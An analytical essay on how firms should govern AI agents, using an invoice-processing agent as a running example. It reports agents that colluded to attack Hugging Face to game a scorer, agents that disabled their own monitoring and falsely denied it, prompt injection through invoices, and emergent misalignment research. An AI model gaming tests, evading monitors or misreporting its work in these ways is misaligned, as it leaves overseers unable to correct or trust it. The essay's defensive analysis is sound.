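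Managers also accept recommendations from human staff without checking them, and firms often intend this. There would be little point in hiring an accountant if the finance director had to redo the accounts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who has not looked into the options can do well to follow a subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough. A firm has some grounds for assuming that a clerk's interests are close to its own, because the clerk wants to keep the job and would be embarrassed by a bad mistake. It cannot assume the same about an AI agent, so it needs some other reason to accept the agent's recommendation unchecked.

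### Which parts of employment carry over

Employment is a bundle of practices, and some have much better equivalents for software than others.

*Hiring* carries over well to agents. The acceptance tests that the tool view calls for do the job of an interview, and do it far better. BNY puts a proposed agent through a sixteen-step process of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations, according to Microsoft. The main difference is that copies of an agent share its faults. Ten clerks will make different mistakes and may notice each other's, but ten copies of an agent may all misread the same supplier's invoices.

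*Training* has an equivalent for agents, but it takes more work than training a person. Sarthak Pattanaik, BNY's chief data and AI officer, told OpenAI (2025) that the human operator is now "the trainer or the nurturer of the digital employee". If someone tells a clerk that a certain supplier bills in euros, the clerk will usually remember. An agent will apply the correction next time only if it has a memory that retains it or somebody changes its instructions. The firm then has to check that the change has not broken anything else. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Microsoft describes reviewers at BNY who sent back some of a digital employee's responses because the reviewers were used to the old way of working, not because the responses were wrong. The team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", as it would with a new hire. If an agent is retrained until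 its reviewers stop complaining, it could simply learn their habits.

*Incentives* such as performance targets work for an AI agent only as measurements. A supervisor can use a target to judge whether the invoice agent is doing well enough, just as with a clerk, but the target doesn't give the agent a reason to try harder. Developers do use rewards to shape a model during training, before the firm buys it, and the firm has no say in what they reward.

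*Sanction* has no working equivalent for an AI agent, for the reasons the tool view gives. The firm can take away an agent's permissions after a mistake, which limits further damage, but this threat cannot deter the agent as the prospect of a reprimand deters a person. Deterrence has to work on people and companies instead. For example, the firm's contract could require the supplier to pay for certain errors, much as a temp agency might pay for errors by the staff it sends.

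An AI agent is easier to dismiss than an employee. The firm revokes its login and owes no notice or severance pay. But this is practical only if somebody else can take over the work. If the clerks who used to process invoices have left, the finance department may have to keep a mediocre agent.

The analogy is weakest on loyalty, which employers rely on more than they usually say. They expect a clerk to keep supplier prices confidential, to mention a suspicious request that no rule covers, and perhaps to refuse an improper order. A developer can train a model to behave in similar ways, and the firm can test for some of these behaviours. But good behaviour in tests is not the same as loyalty to the firm, and the finance department would be unwise to treat it as such. BNY's practice of limiting what each agent can see is a better approach, because it works whether or not the agent is loyal.

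### The invoice agent on probation

A firm that managed the invoice agent like an employee would give it an account of its own and a one-page job description. The page would list what the agent may do alone, what it must refer to a person and what it may never do. It would also name the agent's supervisor, since Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing each agent with a person ultimately responsible for its work. Accounts departments already have a rule that the person who sets up a supplier should not also approve payments to it, and the firm would apply the same rule to the agent.

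The agent would start on probation. For the first month it might only draft memos, and the manager would compare each one with the invoice and the order. It could then start asking submitters for missing documents, and later schedule payment of routine invoices below £500 from suppliers the firm has used before. The supervisor would raise the limit for one type of invoice at a time, because success with electricity bills is poor evidence that the agent can handle invoices for building work.

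Probation has to be fairly long to prove much. If the agent handles 300 invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a department that processes 300 invoices a day, that would mean three mistakes daily. This estimate holds only if future invoices resemble past ones. The agent would go back on probation after an update to its underlying model.

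Approval outcomes, one of the figures on BNY's dashboard, are easy to collect for the monthly review, but a manager who releases everything unread will give the agent a perfect score. The supervisor should instead take a random sample of invoices and have someone check the documents without seeing the agent's memos. Comparing that person's findings with the memos would show how often the agent misses a discrepancy, and how often the manager releases the payment anyway. These checks would also give at least one person in the department regular practice at processing invoices by hand, which the firm will need if it ever has to dismiss the agent.

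## The view that an AI agent should be guarded against like an insider

Probation works only if an agent's behaviour under close supervision is a fair guide to its behaviour afterwards. A clerk who planned to steal from the firm would also behave well on probation. Security specialists use the term "insider" for someone who could misuse legitimate access, and the US government's definition of an insider threat includes people who do harm unknowingly. Supporters of the insider view would guard against AI agents in the same way, because they assume that any capable agent may at some point act against the firm, whether by mistake, under an outsider's control, or in pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

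### Controls outside the model

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports this view in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He points out that engineers could trace what older software did to a specific piece of code, but nobody can trace a frontier model's output to particular training data or weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them act on it. Nadella concentrates on containing a model that nobody fully understands, and sets aside alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend.

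Nadella would use the controls that companies already apply to powerful staff, such as a separate identity, limited privileges and activity logs, and would put them outside the model. This follows a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. For example, a firm might instruct its invoice agent never to change a supplier's bank details, but the agent could misread the instruction. A supplier database that rejects every change from the agent's account would protect the firm even then.

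Companies should also be able to read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Nadella does not think they can depend on this text, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. A second model can check the first, but relying on that may leave a company with "nested black boxes".

Nadella treats models as insiders because they can make mistakes and attackers can compromise them, not because they are necessarily malicious. An agent that reads documents from strangers is particularly at risk of being compromised. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) explains that agents receive instructions and data in the same natural language, which makes it hard to tell a safe operation from a malicious instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier could put an instruction for the agent in an invoice. If the agent followed it, it would be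 using the firm's login to act for the supplier.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, deals more directly with wrong goals. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of completing the task. A model may not resist being shut down, and it should leave a task unfinished if finishing would require getting round a rule. Microsoft would hardly need to write this down unless a model might otherwise put the task first. The controls in Nadella's essay are there in case models don't behave as the code intends.

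Microsoft also sells such controls. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees* (2026) describes Agent 365, a suite that includes the company's identity and data-labelling products. As the headline suggests, Nadella was comparing agents to employees only a few months before the essay. According to Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026), he compared them to both employees and insiders in Sydney in November. The two views recommend many of the same controls and differ mainly on whether a good record should ever be grounds for lifting them.

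### Goals without feelings

A security team can say that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal without claiming that it wants things the way a person does. The team is taking Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes agency to the system but not experience. It can conclude that the invoice agent might clear invoices in ways the firm would dislike without deciding whether the agent can suffer.

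Economists reason about people in a similar way in principal-agent theory, where an "agent" is anyone who acts on another's behalf. A principal, such as a finance director, delegates work to an agent who knows more about the details and has different interests. The director can't watch everything, so economists use the theory to work out which combination of rewards, monitoring and limits will keep the work close to what the director wants. The theory depends only on what the agent tends to choose, not on what the agent feels.

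The insider view borrows this account of the problem, but can't borrow all the solutions. Suppose a dishonest clerk would gain *G* from a fraud and lose *S* if discovered, and the chance of discovery is *p*. The clerk has a reason to stay honest when

*p* × *S* > *G*

For an agent already in service, *S* is effectively zero, so closer monitoring raises *p* without deterring the agent. Monitoring still lets a person step in, but the firm must rely more on limiting what the agent can reach.

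The comparison with human insiders has another weakness. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI combines the difficulties of both. AI systems need broad and detailed access to do their work, as trusted staff do, and they can outnumber the people guarding against them, as outside attackers can. A bank that vets its treasurer thoroughly can't give the same attention to each of several thousand running copies of an agent.

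### What investigators said about motive in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and then reported on the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

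A flaw in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An AI system labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that took part in the busiest hour, and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60%.

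Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. They had also done the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI ran in the test, and acknowledged that they would have struggled to notice if it had misled them. This method would have broken Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work, but three people could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves.

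The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only a handful that considered it. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, so the evidence fits a determined effort to pass a test better than a plot against OpenAI's staff. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a later section covers the case.

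The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's set-up didn't check this, and the agents could have passed much earlier with answers they already had. The actual scoring therefore can't explain why they kept going. To explain it, investigators have to mention what the agents took to be true, even if that phrase is only shorthand for something in the model's computations. This is perhaps the best reason for investigators to use the language of beliefs and goals.

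OpenAI described two incidents in October that happened during internal coding tasks and were not among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives the details. One agent, while making a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told, for a different job, not to send messages. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

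Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed too hard with their assigned work. It also said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

### One incident, three descriptions

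An organisation can describe the missing monitor as a fault, a misread instruction or the result of the agent pursuing a goal. Each description leads to a different repair and puts a different party under scrutiny.

| Description | What would have happened | Remedy | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The agent lost track of the monitor while rewriting the program | Correct the defect and test for it after every update | The developer that supplied the model |
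| Misread instruction | The agent took "match the reference version" to include the monitoring | Write clearer instructions and require separate approval for changes to monitoring | Whoever wrote the instruction or set the defaults |
| Pursued goal | The agent removed the monitor because it stood in the way of finishing | Change what training rewards, and meanwhile remove the agent's access to monitoring | The developer for the training, and the deployer for the access |

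A simple fault is the least likely of the three explanations, since the agent had considered the safeguard before removing it. Choosing between the other two is harder because an agent that is determined to finish may also read its instructions generously, as an employee in a hurry might.

The agent's false denial can be described in the same three ways. If it summarised its work badly, it would need to produce better summaries. If it misunderstood the user's question, the user would need to ask more precisely. If it was protecting the finished task from interference, the firm should not rely on any of its reports.

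OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in these cases, so it would be responsible whichever description was right. When a firm buys an invoice agent, however, the supplier has a financial reason to blame the customer's instructions, and the customer has a financial reason to blame a defect or a badly trained goal. Since neither is a neutral judge of the agent's motives, the finance department would do well to have its own records before a dispute starts.

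### The chimpanzee objection

Researchers can easily see more intention in behaviour than is there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Such anecdotes thrilled researchers, who rarely asked how often an impressive combination would occur by chance.

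The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first enthusiastic about his work with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace suggested that Nim had simply learned that making lots of signs brought the treat sooner.

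Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar weaknesses in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "wants" and "intends" that the evidence does not justify. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then gave them a chance to disable their oversight. Some did, but they may have been following the forceful instruction. A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence. In another experiment, models often changed an answer to match a hint, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

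The paper came out a year before the incidents at OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than most of what the paper criticises, because nobody staged it to see whether agents would misbehave and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. But some of the criticism still applies. The figure of 97 out of 100 covers only agents that joined, so it can't show how they differed from agents that did not. The labels also rest on the agents' own reasoning text. OpenAI's October report describes two cases, which makes it more like the anecdotes about Washoe.

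Better controls would be fairly cheap. OpenAI could repeat the migration task many times with the instruction reworded, and then with a monitor that did not get in the way of finishing. If the new wording alone stopped the agents removing the monitor, that would favour a misread instruction. If they left a monitor alone whenever it cost them nothing, that would favour a pursued goal. (A later section covers experiments that test whether training teaches models to seek reward.)

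Nim's story also gives the insider view a little support. Terrace denied that Nim used grammar, but he still explained Nim's behaviour by a goal, getting the orange. Something similar may be true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wanting a passing score was reason enough for a firm to be wary of them, even if they had no grand or lasting aim.

### Precaution and what it costs

Summerfield and colleagues give several reasons why scheming is possible in principle, including the many examples of human deception in training data. They ask for better science because they take the danger seriously, but a firm has to set permissions before that science is finished. Supporters of the insider view reply that precaution is justified if an agent could plausibly have a wrong goal, even if nobody has proven that it does.

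The reply is mostly right, but "plausible" needs a number, however rough. A control is worth having if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a loss, *L* is its size, *r* is the share of it the control would prevent and *c* is the control's yearly cost. Suppose that locking suppliers' bank details costs the finance department £6,000 a year in extra work and would prevent 90% of a £200,000 loss. The lock pays for itself if the yearly chance of the loss is above about 3.3%. That chance includes ordinary errors and fraud by outsiders as well as wrong goals, so a manager who thinks talk of scheming is nonsense might still want the lock.

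Other controls make sense only if the agent might be deceptive. A firm could pay someone to search the agent's reasoning for signs of concealment, or plant fake invoices to see whether the agent behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. The case for these controls depends much more on the evidence that Summerfield and colleagues question. Without some estimate of *p*, a firm could justify any amount of this work by imagining a large enough loss.

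Controls also slow work down. If the agent has to request access every time it needs a contract, staff may get tired of approving the requests and give it permanent access to the whole folder. Or they may turn to an agent that nobody has approved. *Beware of double agents* warns about these "shadow agents", which the security team can't monitor because it doesn't know they exist.

Serious misconduct is presumably rare, so most alarms can be false even when a monitor seldom flags innocent cases. A department that handles 300 invoices a day processes about 75,000 a year. Suppose that five of these involve serious misconduct, and that a monitor catches four of the five but also flags 1% of the innocent invoices. It will raise about 754 alarms, of which only four are real. Someone who has investigated a hundred alarms and found nothing will probably check the next one less carefully.

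The same people also have to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a misread quantity or a purchase order from the wrong year. A reviewer looking for signs of bad intent could easily miss these, because a wrong tax code doesn't look suspicious. Most of an invoice agent's errors are probably of this kind, so the random checks from its probation should continue alongside any security monitoring.

Even expensive controls have limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent more incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents become more capable. Containing an agent is easier for a finance department than for an AI laboratory, because the department's agent needs far less freedom and has no reason to run hacking tools.

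### The invoice agent as an insider

The firm would first decide what the agent can access. Neely points out that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and signing authority are separate questions. Different people answer them and record the answers in an audited register. The invoice agent's entry might allow it to read invoices, orders and supplier records, and to write draft memos. It could propose a payment, but an ordinary program with fixed rules would add the payment to the next payment run only if the supplier, order number and bank details matched the firm's records. The agent could not change those records or its own permissions.

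The firm would also store the log of what the agent read and did where the agent cannot alter it. An auditor could then compare the log with the approval memo, which gives the agent's version of events. Someone outside the finance department should control the alerts, so that neither the agent nor a busy manager can switch them off.

A named person on each shift would have the authority to stop the agent mid-task without first having to prove misconduct. The stop should suspend the agent's login and freeze the payment run, because the agent could ignore a message asking it to stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The firm could therefore hold every scheduled payment until the next morning, so that a person has time to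 notice a problem and cancel it. After a stop, the person on shift would compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The department should practise this occasionally, or it might discover during an emergency that nobody knows who can restart the payment run.

The firm should also let the invoice agent return an invoice marked "cannot match", and should count this as a properly completed job in the monthly figures. Otherwise it would be judging the agent by how many invoices it clears while telling it to leave some uncleared. The change would cost the firm almost nothing. The Hugging Face attack suggests this measure because many of those agents had impossible tasks, and some saw no way to tell a person what was happening.

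If the agent attaches the wrong order, the manager will probably ask it why, and it will give a fluent answer. One of OpenAI's agents gave its user a false account of its own work, so the manager should read the log before accepting the explanation.

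## The view that an AI assistant is a character played by a language model

When the invoice agent tells the manager "I matched the order by its amount", "I" could refer to the neural network, which is also writing code and poems for thousands of other customers, or to the polite accounts assistant that the manager has been dealing with. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) favour the second answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They think that users talk mainly to "the Assistant", something like a character in a story the network is writing, and that people can predict much of what an AI system will do by asking what this character would do.

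### From predicting text to playing a part

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as novels, news articles, computer code and forum arguments continue. People with beliefs and aims wrote most of this text, and a model can predict it more easily if it can work out who is writing. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

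Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy encyclopedia to show how this could happen. One type of author believed one set of facts, another believed a different set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whose type was not stated. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 of these articles. The model's articles contradicted one another, but 64% of them were consistent with one of the first two types of author. Andreas could also identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article.

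*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their values stay the same.

A pre-trained model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. In the second stage, post-training, the developer reinforces accurate and helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. Marks and colleagues believe that this refines the Assistant without changing what kind of thing it is. They compare post-training to weighing evidence. The model starts with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example strengthens the ones that predicted it:

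*P*(character | response) ∝ *P*(response | character) × *P*(character)

A character is more probable after a given response if it was likely to give that response and was already fairly probable. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the instructions and the conversation can still affect which one appears.

Marks and colleagues credit these ideas to Andreas and several others, including janus, a pseudonymous writer who described language models as simulators in 2022.

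### The character and the network

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet. People can discuss what Hamlet believes and wants, even though he isn't real, without attributing those beliefs and wants to Shakespeare. On the persona view, people can likewise take the intentional stance towards the Assistant, the character the network plays. For example, a manager can reason that the Assistant believes an invoice is a duplicate and will therefore recommend rejecting it. Attributing that belief to the network is much less safe, because the network may be playing a character with different beliefs for another customer.

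In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish more sharply between the language model, or simulator, and the characters it plays. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and only the characters can appear to have them. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a language model need not pick one, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the model generate its reply again, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

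The agent may explain the wrong purchase order in the same way. Unless it recorded a reason when it attached the order, it may be making up an answer that fits the file. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the answer many times as a rough check, because invented answers tend to vary widely. The manager could ask the question in ten copies of the same conversation and ignore the reasons given if they all differed, though even matching reasons could be wrong.

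Shanahan and colleagues thought that an agent playing a role can still do harm. If it has access to a bank account, it can send real money, and the victim loses that money even if the agent was only playing a part. They were writing mainly about models before post-training, and thought that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down afterwards. Marks and colleagues think that the distinction largely still holds after post-training, and most of their evidence is about this.

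### Insecure code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found the same effect in four families of models. On a scale where 100 is best, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after training on insecure code, while a copy trained on secure code scored 93.6.

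Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about its author, since someone who slips security flaws into another person's program is probably not a conscientious assistant. The invented figures below show how a single example could change the model's representation of the Assistant.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
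| Conscientious | 98% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 5% | 18% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 59% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would supply it, so the example is weak evidence of which one is writing. Betley's team trained models on the same insecure code with requests like this, and the broad misconduct did not appear in their tests. Anthropic similarly found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but these behaviours stopped when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

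A sceptic could reply that careless programmers write most insecure code, so the theory would have explained the opposite result equally well. In the table's example, if the careless character starts at 20% and the conscientious one at 79.5%, the malicious one still rises from 0.5% to about 19%, rather than to 59%. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change fairly firmly, but not its size, which depends on starting probabilities that nobody has measured. Testing its predictions in new experiments would give better evidence than explaining results afterwards.

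Another result is harder to explain without something like a character. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states.

### Features shared with fictional people

Researchers can also look for characters inside the network by searching for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that one feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model fails to reveal information it has and when it processes stories about people hiding their thoughts. When researchers strengthened features for secrecy or sarcasm in an earlier Claude model, the Assistant became more secretive or sarcastic.

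*The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles, from editor to jester, inside three open models. Marks and colleagues report that the default Assistant lay close to helpful, professional human types, and that the dimension that set it apart was already present in the pre-trained versions of the models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly finds that researchers can detect representations of emotion as accurately before post-training as after. These findings fit the claim that developers make the Assistant largely from material the model learned from human writing.

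However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may be selective. Features that come from human writing may be easier for humans to recognise than features the network develops later. If so, researchers will tend to find the features the theory predicts and miss others.

### Mistakes that no character would make

AI systems also do things that no sensible character would do. Marks and colleagues mention models that were good at mathematics but claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The researchers also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said it was true.

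They think that in such cases the network is trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will give a chemist character the same mistake. This is plausible, but it protects the theory from refutation, because humanlike behaviour supports it and any other behaviour can be explained as bad acting. At work, it means an agent can have the manner of a good accountant and still make mistakes that no accountant would.

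Some of the misconduct may also occur because the model plays its character badly. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale 19% of the time before the extra training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Answers from the same character also became less consistent. Harmful training may therefore damage a model's ability to play any character, as well as steering it towards a worse one.

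### Several characters, or something else

A single malicious character doesn't explain all the results. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad material. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice became harmful and nearly always said they resembled a misaligned AI. The copies trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice also became harmful, but always said they resembled an aligned AI. A firm that asked the second group about their character would have got a reassuring but false answer.

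Context can also bring out a different character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model then gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were bad when the question came in a similar teaching request. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. They also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. This model gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

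Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". Marks and colleagues can accept this, since their theory allows for a range of Assistants. But the theory is less useful for predicting what a firm's agent will do next if the character may change when somebody mentions a particular topic, such as fish.

Marks and colleagues are least sure whether the character is the only source of goals. At one extreme, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In an intermediate case, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics.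 The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know about those Olympics, so the model would mislead users without any character lying.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's traits may have influenced how the model wrote the user's part, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles the matter,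 and they expect that much longer post-training could create more goals outside any character.

### What a deploying organisation would do differently

Marks and colleagues write for developers, who can retrain a model. A firm that buys a model can usually change only the model's role, so the advice below is an inference from their theory.

First, the firm would treat an agent's role description as something that changes how the agent behaves. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a trait can be rare under a model's default instructions but common under instructions that ask for it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested one model on the same 500 tasks under 15 role descriptions, and looked for roles that measurably changed which tasks it preferred. An employee who rewrites an agent's role description to make it friendlier may also change its decisions.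 The firm should require the same approval for such an edit as for a change to the agent's permissions.

The firm should also consider what its instructions imply about the character. Marks and colleagues would not train a model to claim that it has no confidential instructions, because this could teach it that the Assistant lies. They would train it to say that it can't disclose them. A finance department might likewise be tempted to have its agent tell unpaid suppliers that "payment is being processed" when it isn't. This casts the agent as a clerk who lies when it is convenient, and the same clerk writes the manager's approval memos. It would be safer to have the agent say that it can't discuss payment dates. (Instructions don't alter the network as training does, so the effect may well be smaller.)

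Second, the firm would test for shifts in character, using its own role description and repeating each test many times. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour still gave bad answers 0.41% of the time when instructions resembled the original training. At that rate, a tester would need about 730 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, compared with about 41 attempts at a rate of 7.1%.

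The tests should also vary the wording widely. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive suppressed behaviour best when they put the network in a state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than the text of the prompts alone, so a customer who can see only the text may not be able to tell which prompts are risky. But most firms have little reason to fear ordinary instructions, because the harmless prompts that brought out misconduct in Dubiński and colleagues' specially trained models did not do so in the original model.

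Third, the firm would keep the supplier's responsibility for the model separate from its own responsibility for the role. When something goes wrong, the firm could repeat the case with plain instructions, then try the same role description with another supplier's model. If the agent fails even with plain instructions, the model is probably at fault. If several models fail in the same role, the firm should check its role description. If a harmless role causes problems in only one model, that model's supplier should still explain the fault, even though it appears only under the firm's instructions. A later section covers the legal position, which is a separate matter.

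### The invoice agent's part

Suppose the finance department has two drafts of the agent's role description. The first describes a careful accounts clerk who recommends holding any invoice with a missing document. The second describes a "payments champion" who keeps suppliers happy and never lets a queue build up. Both give the agent the same permissions, but the persona view gives the department reason to expect the champion to recommend approval more often. The department could test this by running 50 doubtful invoices 20 times under each description and comparing the recommendations.

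The department should then repeat the test with some distressed e-mails from suppliers in the file. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can move a model away from its usual Assistant character. If this happens to the invoice agent, the department could start a new conversation for each invoice, so that weeks of pleading from one supplier don't affect the agent's decisions about others.

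When the agent makes a mistake, the department would need to know whether it played the wrong character or played the right one badly. *R²A* (2026) makes a similar distinction between selecting a persona and carrying it out. An agent that approves a doubtful invoice to please a supplier may need a different role description. If it reads 03/04 as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April, rewriting its personality is unlikely to help, and it may need a clearer date format instead.

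A second model from another supplier would be a better check on the memos than the same model in the role of a suspicious auditor. The auditor would be a different character from the clerk and might well question things that the clerk let through. But the same network would be playing both parts, so the auditor could easily misread the date too.

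## Which view predicts what AI systems do

A manager may worry that the invoice agent will misread a date and that it will hide the mistake. The first worry is about competence, or what the agent can do, and the second is about conduct, or what it tries to do. People often predict both by comparing the agent with a person. A plausible hypothesis is that such comparisons mislead people more about an AI system's competence than about its conduct.

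### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI. In their ability model, which describes how people judge each other, a person's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the task's difficulty, so someone who solves a hard problem is probably able and someone who fails an easy one probably isn't. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions, which work well because a pupil who can do algebra can nearly always add.

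The trouble starts when people apply the model to AI and use human difficulty to do it:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, *λ*, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose clerks misread a supplier's handwriting 2% of the time and the agent misreads it 30% of the time. A manager with a *λ* of 0.75 would expect the agent to misread it 9% of the time.

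To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the questions to ChatGPT, which in August 2023 ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people, and failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard. These scores are out of date, but the experiment only needed a system like GPT-3.5, whose mistakes did not depend on how hard people found the questions.

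In the prediction experiment, 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered a question correctly, and 911 others estimated the same for ChatGPT. Each participant tried the question before making an estimate. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of people who got a question wrong, estimates fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, but it got roughly 80% of both.

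Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. A survey that measured only this estimate would have shown no error in their beliefs.

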